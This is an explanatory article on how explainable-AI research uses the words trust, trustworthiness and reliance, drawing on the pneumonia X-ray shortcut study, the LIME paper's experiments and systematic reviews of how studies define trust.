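# What "trust" and "trustworthiness" mean in explainable AI research

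## Models, explanations and the two sides of trust

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people why an AI model gave a particular output. The field exists because many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read. A neural network that sorts chest X-rays may combine millions of numbers, and a doctor would learn nothing from looking at them. An XAI method instead provides something smaller, such as a short list of words or a highlighted patch of the image.

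Researchers in explainable AI often give trust as a reason for their work. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) observed in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that many studies assume explaining a model will raise people's trust in it. Experiments testing this assumption have given mixed results. Part of the difficulty is that "trust" can mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, depending on the author, and the meaning of "trustworthy" varies nearly as much. These differences are easier to see with a concrete model.

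### How a classifier learns, and how developers test it

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray or an email, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, spam or not spam. Developers train the model on examples rather than writing its rule by hand. They collect a large number of examples, attach the right answer to each (its label), and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. A feature is any part of the input that the model can use for this, such as a word, an image region or a patient's age. The training procedure contains no medical knowledge, so it gives weight to whatever helps match the labels.

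A model may match its training examples only because it has memorized them, so developers test it on labelled examples kept out of training. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. This measures how well the model does on new cases collected from the same places in the same way. Using it to predict accuracy in another place assumes that cases there resemble the held-out set.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested that assumption on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and held back a fifth of the patients. Accuracy would be misleading here because only 1.2% of the NIH images showed pneumonia, so a model that never found any would still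 be right on almost 99% of them. The team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

The most likely reason is that the network used the hospital an image came from as a clue to whether it showed pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. When the two collections are combined, about 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia come from NIH. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking the images by hospital alone. A network can also easily detect the hospital from the image, and one they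 trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, where the clue is useless, its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

They then tested this more directly, using training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out images. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the held-out score went up, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the team could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. The direction of the effect still seems well supported.

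A link of this kind is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds between a feature and the answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. Held-out accuracy cannot expose it, because the held-out examples contain the same link and using it raises the model's score. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on where people will use the model, not only on whether the feature looks medical. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) bases its distinction on the same point. Older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that uses signs of age may be more accurate in most hospitals, but relying on a link found only in one hospital's patients will cause errors at other hospitals.

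The problem persists in models newer than those of 2018. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add signs of a single disease to X-rays with no findings, and gave the edited images to several current models. In every model, the edits also changed predictions for diseases the researchers had not added; for instance, adding signs of fluid in the lungs could change the prediction for hernia. The editing tool may have caused some of these changes, since it often enlarged the heart as well.

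### What a feature attribution looks like

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a weight for its contribution. The standard illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single case. In the example, a classifier predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation shows three entries from the patient's record. Sneeze and headache are in green because they count for the diagnosis, and "no fatigue" is in red because it counts against it.

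A doctor can check this list against her medical knowledge, which she could not do with the bare word "flu". She knows that people with flu often sneeze and have headaches, and that flu usually tires them, so all three entries point the way she would expect, including the one that counts against the diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable largely because they allow this comparison. If the entries had made no medical sense, she would have had grounds to reject the prediction.

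Readers can easily infer too much from the list. The weights describe the model rather than the disease, so a large weight on "headache" means that headache strongly affected this prediction, whether or not it should have. The list covers only one patient, and it doesn't show whether that patient has the flu, because a model can use sensible symptoms and still be wrong.

With images, an attribution marks regions instead of words. *ExSum* describes a COVID-19 dataset in which most of the positive X-rays come from one specialist hospital and carry its watermark.

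A model could score very well on that collection by detecting the watermark. According to *ExSum* (2022), an attribution would then put an abnormally high weight on the watermark region. A reader with no knowledge of neural networks could see that something was wrong. This works only if the attribution is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. A clue spread thinly over the whole image would be much harder to spot than a watermark.

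### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Reading the flu list may lead the doctor to trust the classifier more, but it doesn't make the classifier more trustworthy, because the classifier will still make the same mistakes.

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, much as the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See did in 2004. It lists two definitions of trustworthiness, as a property that leads people to trust the system and as a property that justifies their trust. A confident tone or a tidy screen might lead people to trust a system without justifying that trust. Only the second definition allows for people trusting a system they ought not to trust, and most of the worry about trust in AI is about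 such misplaced trust.

Peters and Visser also list influences on trust other than the system's merits, including the user's expertise, personality and culture, and the perceived risk of the task. So trust can rise or fall while trustworthiness stays the same, and a user may trust or not trust a system whether or not it is trustworthy. A pneumonia classifier can illustrate all four combinations.

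| | The model is trustworthy | The model is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor trusts it** | It has held up on her own hospital's patients, and she knows this. | She has read about its 0.931 and does not know that it does worse at her hospital. |
| **The doctor does not trust it** | It has held up on her own hospital's patients, but she dislikes the idea of a computer reading X-rays. | She has watched it miss cases and no longer believes it. |

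Real cases of people distrusting a trustworthy system are hard to establish, because someone must first show that the system deserves trust. Self-driving cars are a possible case. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car, while six in ten said they were afraid to. Whether those drivers are too cautious depends on how well the cars drive, which a survey of drivers cannot show.

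Reliance is acting on a system's output. Researchers can observe reliance, but they generally have to ask people about their attitudes. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for distinguishing trust, an attitude, from reliance because attitudes make behaviour more or less likely but do not determine it. They cite a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were then equally likely to rely on any of them.

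People also rely on systems they say they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students, who thought their teaching assistants were more dependable than AI but still went to AI for help. One explained that AI makes mistakes, "but I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Eight students' accounts are weak evidence of how common this is, but they do show that it happens. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports on a larger sample of software developers, in which 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. Unless very different people answered the two questions, many of the developers who distrusted the tools' accuracy must also have used them or planned to.

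People do not always distinguish trust from reliance in ordinary speech. In interviews reported in *More Than Accuracy* (2020), four people regarded trusting a system and relying on it as the same thing, three more called them similar or mostly the same, and another said that he would rely on a system but not trust it. People answering a questionnaire that asks "do you trust this system?" may therefore interpret the question differently. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports that a widely accepted view in philosophy treats trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". On that view, nobody can trust a system without relying on it, whereas Scharowski and colleagues hold that a person can.

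In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting incorrect advice from an AI system over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A count of how often people follow the system does not show how often they make either error. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a doctor follows it in 70 cases, 60 where it is right and 10 where it is wrong. She makes 30 errors, because she rejects 20 correct answers and accepts 10 incorrect ones. With explanations, she follows it in 90 cases. If the model is right in all 20 additional cases, the explanations have helped her cut her errors to 10. If it is right in only 10 of them, she rejects 10 correct answers and accepts 20 incorrect ones, so she still makes 30 errors.

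An experimenter who counts only how often the person follows the model will report the same rise either way, from 70% to 90%. A questionnaire might show a rise or no change, and Scharowski and colleagues found that researchers call both kinds of measurement "trust". The model still gets 20 cases out of 100 wrong, unless a developer uses the explanations to find and repair a fault. So when researchers report that an explanation "increases trust", it can be unclear whether the person's attitude, the person's behaviour or the system has changed, and whether the change is good.

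## How explainable AI papers appeal to trust without defining it

Ribeiro and colleagues' paper introducing LIME is a good place to look for what explainable AI researchers mean by trust, because so many of them cite it. For *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) collected 1,156 articles that measure people's trust in AI. The LIME paper was the most cited of these, with 9,120 citations by May 2023, compared with 700 for the next.

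Ribeiro and colleagues define trusting a prediction to mean that a user "trusts an individual prediction sufficiently to take some action based on it". They define trusting a model to mean that the user "trusts a model to behave in reasonable ways if deployed". Both definitions are circular because they use the verb "trusts" to explain what trusting is.

The circularity matters because several words with different meanings could replace "trust" in the definition. A doctor might *believe* that the flu prediction is right, *feel comfortable* with it, or *be prepared to follow* it. An experimenter could measure any of these and say that the result concerns trust as the LIME paper defines it.

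Other passages in the paper are more specific but inconsistent. In one, users need to be confident that a model will perform well on real-world data, which makes trust a belief about performance. In another, Ribeiro and colleagues write that people can "accept (trust) or reject a prediction", which makes it a behaviour. When they tested LIME with people, they asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or which of several classifiers they would choose.

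Benk and colleagues conclude that the LIME paper does not define trust at all. This seems slightly harsh, since the paper usefully distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model. A doctor can sensibly reject one odd prediction from a model she trusts in general, and she learns little about the model's next thousand predictions from one convincing explanation. But the distinction concerns what she trusts and leaves trust itself undefined.

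### The claim that explanations foster trust

Many researchers make claims about trust without trying to define it. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) cite nearly 70 works that connect trust and explainability, and draw from them what they call the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that explainability is a suitable means of fostering stakeholders' trust, where stakeholders are people who use the system or are affected by it.

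Kästner and colleagues quote twelve fairly direct statements linking explainability to trust. One reads, "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". According to another, explainability "will also enhance trust at the user side". These are different claims. If explanations are necessary for trust, people should not trust systems that lack them, but Kästner and colleagues cite studies in which some people trusted automated systems highly from the start. Those studies don't settle whether adding an explanation raises trust. The quotations are illustrations, not a random sample, so they show that researchers make such claims but not how often.

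Kästner and colleagues also quote five more cautious statements, most of which say that explanations help people reach an *appropriate* level of trust. Under this version, an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. If an attribution shows the doctor that her classifier relies on a hospital's watermark, she should trust it less. Under the plain hypothesis, that would be a failure, and some of the experiments that Kästner and colleagues cite against the plain hypothesis found that trust fell. The cautious version is harder to test, though, because a researcher must first establish how much trust the system deserves.

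Kästner and colleagues do define trustworthiness. They call a system trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague. Because the definition requires justification, they accept that a new cancer detection system can be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing of how it works. An accurate explanation could then make the system trustworthy to the oncologist without changing the system, which would be impossible if trustworthiness depended only on how the system behaves. Two researchers who define trustworthiness differently could therefore agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether explanations make AI more trustworthy.

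### Lipton's questions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers presented interpretability, roughly how well people can understand a model, as a prerequisite for trust. He asked what trust meant and considered several answers.

Trust could mean feeling comfortable with a model. A person may be more comfortable with a model she understands, even if the understanding has no obvious use. Explanations could well produce this feeling, and a questionnaire could measure it. But under this definition, an explanation that made people comfortable with a bad model would count as a success.

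Trust might also mean willingness to hand over control to a model. Lipton points out that this depends on which cases the model gets right, as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and a model each read 90 of 100 X-rays correctly. If they are wrong about the same ten, she can hand over the work without losing accuracy. If the model's ten errors are all on X-rays she reads correctly, she has a reason to keep checking it, and together they could in principle get all 100 right. Deciding whether it is safe to hand over control therefore requires a record of both the doctor's and the model's errors, and it isn't clear that an explanation of the model would add much to that record.

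The simplest definition of trust is confidence that a model will perform well. Lipton objects that, under this definition, a sufficiently accurate model would already be trustworthy and interpretability would add nothing. Explainable AI researchers who justify their work by appealing to trust therefore need a different definition.

The usual reply is that a model's accuracy in use may differ from the accuracy its developers measured, as with the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues. Ribeiro and colleagues give another example, a text classifier that labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly but used words such as "Posting" that had nothing to do with the subject.

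Using a model can also change the conditions it was trained on. Lipton describes a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment, it would give patients with asthma less aggressive treatment, and the pattern would no longer hold. Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because those records date from before anyone used the model.

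This reply answers only part of Lipton's objection, because it shows that held-out accuracy is not enough but not that explanations are the remedy. Zech and colleagues found their network's weakness without explanations, by testing it on images from another hospital system. Where developers can collect labelled cases from the place of use, such a test is more direct and gives a numerical result. The argument for explanations seems strongest where such a test is impossible because the model is not yet in use, or where people care about something the test does not measure.

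Lipton's example of an unmeasured aim is predictive policing, in which police forces use a model's crime forecasts to decide where to send officers. Someone might trust the model to make accurate forecasts, but not to account for racial bias in its training data or for its own effects, since heavier policing of some neighbourhoods can perpetuate a cycle of imprisonment. She could reasonably say either that she trusts the model or that she does not. High accuracy would not settle her worries, and might even be a symptom of the problem if officers record more crime wherever the model sends them.

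Trust in this last sense is confidence that a model will do well under real conditions, judged by people's actual aims. This is probably the best reading of "reasonable ways if deployed" in the LIME paper. Someone must specify those aims, and the LIME paper leaves that to the user.

### The definition the field seems to use

An explanation can support this kind of confidence only if the reader can use a list of features to draw conclusions about cases nobody has tested. In practice, readers check the features against what they know of the subject, as the doctor did with the flu list. In *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021) write that explainable AI research lacks a clear definition of trust or trustworthiness, even though improving trust is one of its main motives. They think the field has implicitly adopted this check as its definition, so that a model counts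 as trustworthy if its predictions rest on factors that domain experts find acceptable and not on spurious correlations.

De Bie and colleagues make this diagnosis in one sentence, citing the LIME paper, and did not survey the literature to establish it. It fits that paper well. Ribeiro and colleagues say that nobody can trust the text classifier once its features are visible, even before any test on new posts. But they also say that some of these features would not generalize, so they may regard odd features as *evidence* of future errors rather than as what makes a model untrustworthy. De Bie and colleagues do not separate these two readings. For their own method, which scores individual predictions, they use a different definition, based on agreement with the training data.

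### How many papers define trust

Systematic reviews give a better idea of how common the omission is, although they cover research on trust in AI generally, not only work on explanations. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) examined 83 papers reporting experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. Only 22 defined trust, using 11 different definitions. All 11 treat trust as an attitude, but only eight mention positive expectations and only three mention vulnerability (having something to lose). *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* lists the definitions, one of which combines confidence in a robot's decisions with the likelihood of following them, and so covers both a belief and a behaviour.

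Reviewers of other parts of the literature have made similar counts. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) covers users' trust in many kinds of AI system, and *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) covers research on robots. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) covers healthcare studies, and *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) covers journal articles that measure trust with multi-item questionnaires. Two sources of definitions recur: Lee and See's 2004 account of trust as an attitude, and a 1995 paper on organizations by Roger Mayer and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions.

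| Review | Articles that define trust | Most common source |
|---|---|---|
| Vereschak and colleagues | 22 of 83 (27%) | Lee and See (10 articles) |
| *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* | 7 of 23 (30%) | Mayer and colleagues (4) |
| Mertz and colleagues | 15 of 40 (38%) | None; no two articles share a definition |
| *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* | About 71% | Lee and See (6) |
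| Aquilino and colleagues | 32 of 45 (71%) | Mayer and colleagues (13) |

The range from 27% to 71% probably reflects the reviewers' choices as much as real differences between fields. Aquilino and colleagues excluded conference papers because they wanted studies with sound questionnaires, whereas 79 of the 83 papers that Vereschak and colleagues examined came from conferences. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a definition. The 2023 review of user trust separates out eight articles that "conceptualized" trust without defining it. Including them would raise its figure from 7 to 15 of 23. The robot review counts even definitions that authors made up for a single article. Of the five reviews, the one by Vereschak and colleagues is probably the closest to explainable AI, since experiments on explanations usually have people make decisions with a model's advice.

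The table also suggests that there may be no standard definition. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes Lee and See's definition as the most commonly used in research on human trust in AI. It is the most common in two of the five reviews, but only two of the 45 articles that Aquilino and colleagues reviewed adopt Lee and See's framework. Some definitions treat trust as an attitude, and others treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention to act. Two papers that both define trust carefully may therefore be studying different things.

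Citing a definition of trust doesn't guarantee using it. About a quarter of the articles that Benk and colleagues collected cite Lee and See. Of the 128 most cited articles, which they read closely, 56 applied no theoretical model of trust and only six derived hypotheses from one. Authors often cited a well-known account in the introduction and never returned to it. Some justified measuring trust only by noting that other researchers measure it. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" is simply a convenient word, which is a reasonable question given these figures.

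### Whether practice has improved

There is little evidence that a larger share of papers defined trust in 2025 and 2026 than before. Two reviews published in 2025 cover only earlier papers. Aquilino and colleagues published theirs in July but covered articles from before December 2023, and Mertz and colleagues published theirs in December from a search made in March 2024.

For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2026), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. They found 235 full papers containing the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43. They excluded papers that discuss the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it, so their review cannot show how many papers use the word loosely.

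Even the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues kept in their review disagree about what "trustworthiness" means. The review sorts the papers' definitions and broader conceptions into seven themes, including transparency, fairness, technical robustness and effects on society. About a quarter of the papers treat transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness. If transparency is part of what the word means, explaining a model makes it more trustworthy by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. For example, seven of the papers assess a system's trustworthiness by what its users do, such as how often they agree with it.

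The clearest change is that some researchers have stopped using trust as their main measure. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that count over-reliance and under-reliance, and most of the 22 they selected date from 2023 to 2025. An experimenter can count these errors without deciding what trust is, which seems like an improvement. But the sample is small and includes only experiments that use such measures, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the field. The 22 papers also contain three different views of what makes reliance appropriate, and 20 of them still report subjective ratings.

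## Trustworthiness as the use of features that make sense to an expert

De Bie and colleagues inferred that Ribeiro and colleagues consider a model trustworthy if it uses sensible features. Ribeiro and colleagues never write this, but the inference can be checked against how they judge actual models, which is by looking at the features. In Data Skeptic's podcast interview *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro said of a classifier that sorts posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, "I know what the model should be using". If the model used words unrelated to either subject, Ribeiro would know that something was wrong.

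To apply the definition, someone needs a model they can run, an explanation that lists the features it uses, and a judge who can sort those features into reasonable and unreasonable. Nobody needs to know the right answers. The judge may also know things that no score contains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* that people often have good intuitions that are hard to capture in evaluation metrics.

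### How LIME finds the features

LIME supplies the list of features. It remains one of the most widely used methods in the field. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025. LIME works on any classifier because it only sends inputs to the model and records the outputs.

LIME first divides the input into pieces a person can recognize, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. The model may internally use something much harder to read, such as long lists of numbers standing for words, but the explanation is still in terms of these pieces.

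Next, LIME perturbs the input by making many copies with randomly chosen pieces missing, then runs each copy through the model. The 2016 blog post *LIME* illustrates this with the sentence "I hate this movie". The table uses the post's sentences, but the probabilities are invented.

| Text sent to the model | Words removed | Probability of "negative review" |
|---|---|---|
| I hate this movie | 0 | 0.95 |
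| I hate movie | 1 | 0.94 |
| I this movie | 1 | 0.42 |
| I hate | 2 | 0.93 |
| I movie | 2 | 0.41 |

The probability drops sharply whenever "hate" is missing and barely changes otherwise. Anyone can see this when the text has only four words, but for a long email and thousands of copies, LIME has to estimate each word's effect statistically.

Before doing so, it weights each copy by its closeness to the original, since a copy with most of its words missing is weak evidence about the case being explained. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $x$ is the original, $z$ is the copy, $D$ is the distance between them, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. In Knab and colleagues' version, $D^2$ is the number of pieces removed. If $\sigma^2$ is 4, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.78 and a copy missing three gets 0.47.

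Finally, LIME fits a simple model to the weighted copies. From a chosen family of simple models, it picks the one that makes this total as small as possible:

$$L(g) + \Omega(g), \qquad \text{where } L(g) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier under examination, and $f(z)$ is the probability it gives for the class in question. $G$ is the family of simple models, and $g$ is one of them. The vector $z'$ has a 1 for each piece the copy still contains and a 0 for each missing piece. $L(g)$ is the total squared difference between the outputs of the simple model and the classifier, with close copies counting for more. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

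Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for $G$, so $g$ adds up one weight for each piece present. Their penalty is zero if at most $K$ pieces have nonzero weights and infinite otherwise, which forces the explanation to be short, or "sparse". Finding the exact solution is impractical, so they first choose $K$ pieces with Lasso, a regression method that drives most weights to zero. They then fit the weights of those pieces by least squares, and these weights are the explanation. With 5,000 copies on a laptop, this took under three seconds for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

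LIME's explanation approximates the classifier around one case, and it can miss features the classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot reveal that the model relies on the tone, because the tone is not in any one patch. If the classifier is very non-linear even close to the case, no short sum of weights will fit it well, although LIME can report how bad the fit is. Knab and colleagues note that two runs on the same case can give different explanations, because LIME generates the altered copies at random.

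Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness on two kinds of classifier that people can read directly. The classifiers were trained to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. Each used at most ten features for any review, so the researchers knew which features an explanation should contain. LIME found more than 90% of them, which is a good result, but these classifiers were much simpler than the models people need LIME to explain.

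### The removal test

The LIME paper comes closest to formally defining trustworthiness in a simulation. Using the same reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. They assumed that users could recognize these features and would not want a prediction to depend on them. They counted a prediction as trustworthy if removing those features from the review did not change it.

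Let $c(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for input $x$, let $U$ be the set of untrustworthy features, and let $x \setminus U$ be the input without them. Then

$$\text{the prediction for } x \text{ is trustworthy} \iff c(x \setminus U) = c(x).$$

Suppose a classifier adds up weights for the words in a post and predicts atheism if the sum is positive and Christianity if it is negative. For one post the weights, invented for this example, are "Posting" +0.30, "Host" +0.15 and "God" −0.20. The sum is +0.25, so the classifier predicts atheism. A judge who knows that "Posting" and "Host" come from the email header puts both in $U$. Without them the sum is −0.20 and the prediction flips to Christianity, so the original prediction was untrustworthy. This is true even if an atheist did write the post, because the formula does not include the true answer.

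If the post also contains "atheists", with a weight of +0.40, the sum is +0.65 with the header words and +0.20 without them. The prediction is atheism both times, so the prediction passes, although the header words contributed more than "atheists" did. A prediction can therefore pass the test while relying on unreasonable features, as long as removing them does not change the predicted class.

In the simulation, the researchers applied the formula to the real classifier to get the correct verdict. Simulated users saw only the explanation. With LIME's weights, they subtracted the untrustworthy features and checked whether the new sum changed the prediction, as in the example. They reached the correct verdict more reliably with LIME than with the three alternatives, which led them either to reject too many predictions or to accept too many. The comparison was a little uneven because two of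 the alternatives listed features without weights, so the simulated users had to reject any prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy feature, however small its effect.

This experiment supports LIME more than it supports the definition. The researchers chose the untrustworthy features at random, so most were presumably ordinary, useful words, and a prediction that depended on them was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

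Their next simulation did connect features with performance. They added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so it was a weak clue to the answer. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless. The researchers then trained pairs of classifiers until they had two whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Validation accuracy was therefore no help in choosing between them. A simulated user marked the artificial features that appeared in the explanations and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on them. Over 800 runs, simulated users picked the better classifier more often with LIME's explanations than with those from a simpler method that removes words one at a time. But a human judge might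 mistake an artificial feature for a real one, which the simulated user never did.

### The newsgroups classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues used the posts about atheism and Christianity in their work with judges who can make mistakes. The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a well-known collection of messages from internet discussion groups, which contains many accidental clues to which group a message came from. For example, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the name of one frequent poster, Keith, appears in 12% of the atheism messages, and that nobody called Keith posted in the Christianity group.

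*The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the programming library scikit-learn, reports the same problem. It lists "keith" among the ten most informative words for atheism in its own classifier, which sorted posts into four groups. The classifier had an F-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.88, which fell to 0.77 on test posts without headers, signatures and quoted text.

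The test posts contain the same clues. According to *LIME*, "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of them, and only two of the posts that contain it are about Christianity. So Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject from outside the newsgroups. They compared the original classifier with a "cleaned" one, for which they had removed many of the words they thought would not generalize.

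| | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion, yet anyone choosing between the classifiers by held-out accuracy would have picked it.

The researchers instead asked people recruited online, who knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning, to choose between the classifiers. Each person saw six posts with explanations from both classifiers, at most six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. There were four conditions of a hundred people each, which varied the explanation method and how the posts were chosen. In all four, most people chose the cleaned classifier. They did best with LIME and with a "pick"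 procedure that selects posts whose explanations together cover the most important words. If one selected post is explained by "Posting", a second post explained by the same word would add nothing, so the procedure selects one explained by different words.

This is probably the best evidence in the paper for judging models by their features, because real people did the judging and the web pages provided an independent check. But everyone saw explanations of some kind, so it does not show how well people would have chosen from the posts alone. The researchers had also made the better classifier by deleting words that looked wrong to them, and the crowd workers then had to spot that same difference.

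In a further experiment, crowd workers repaired the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten posts with explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without each person's words to make ten new versions. Five new people then worked on each version, and five more on each of the results, which made 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that the web pages existed, so the explanations improved the system itself and not only people's opinion of it. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. With the pick procedure, the workers removed about 200 words between the original classifier and a final version. At least half of the workers chose 174 of those words, and all of them chose 68.

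### Huskies and wolves

The paper's best-known experiment concerns a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the experiment imitates a possibly untrue story from machine learning lectures, about a detector of camouflaged tanks that had instead learned the time of day the photographs were taken. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

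In a test of LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said how they thought the classifier told the animals apart, and whether they trusted it to work well in the real world. "Trust" here is a belief about performance. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had affected each prediction, and answered again.

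Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature, as judged by a majority of three readers, rose from 12 to 25. The students seem to have applied the feature-based definition without being given it. Most of those who had trusted the classifier stopped after seeing only the reasons for its old predictions, with no new mistakes. At least one student must have mentioned snow or the background and still trusted the classifier, since three trusted it and only two mentioned neither.

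This model was bad by design, so only lower trust could be right. An explanation that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall from 10 to 3. To rule that out, the study would also have needed to show that trust in a good classifier held steady or rose. The rise from 12 to 25 is harder to dismiss, because the students had learned something true about how the model worked. Even so, the sample is small, and no control group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations.

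### A wrong answer for a sensible reason

Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a prediction by the Inception network for a picture of a dog that appears to be playing an acoustic guitar. The network's first choice was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32, followed by "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. LIME showed that the wrong first choice came from the fretboard, which looks much the same on electric and acoustic guitars. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier "even if the top predicted class is wrong", because the network is not behaving unreasonably. In the interview, Ribeiro said, "even though the model made a mistake, I still trust it".

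So trustworthiness, under the feature-based definition, is different from correctness. The guitar prediction is wrong, but it counts in the model's favour because it is based on a sensible feature. The *LIME* post has the opposite case, a newsgroup message that a classifier labels correctly "but for the wrong reasons", so the correct label does not count in the classifier's favour. The classifier gave atheism a probability of 0.57, which would drop to about 0.31 without the header words "Host" and "NNTP".

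Some later researchers have restored correctness as a requirement. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) define a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and has plausible reasoning behind it. The guitar prediction would not qualify because it is incorrect. They aimed to replace the human judge with TOKI, a program that decides whether a prediction's reasons are plausible.

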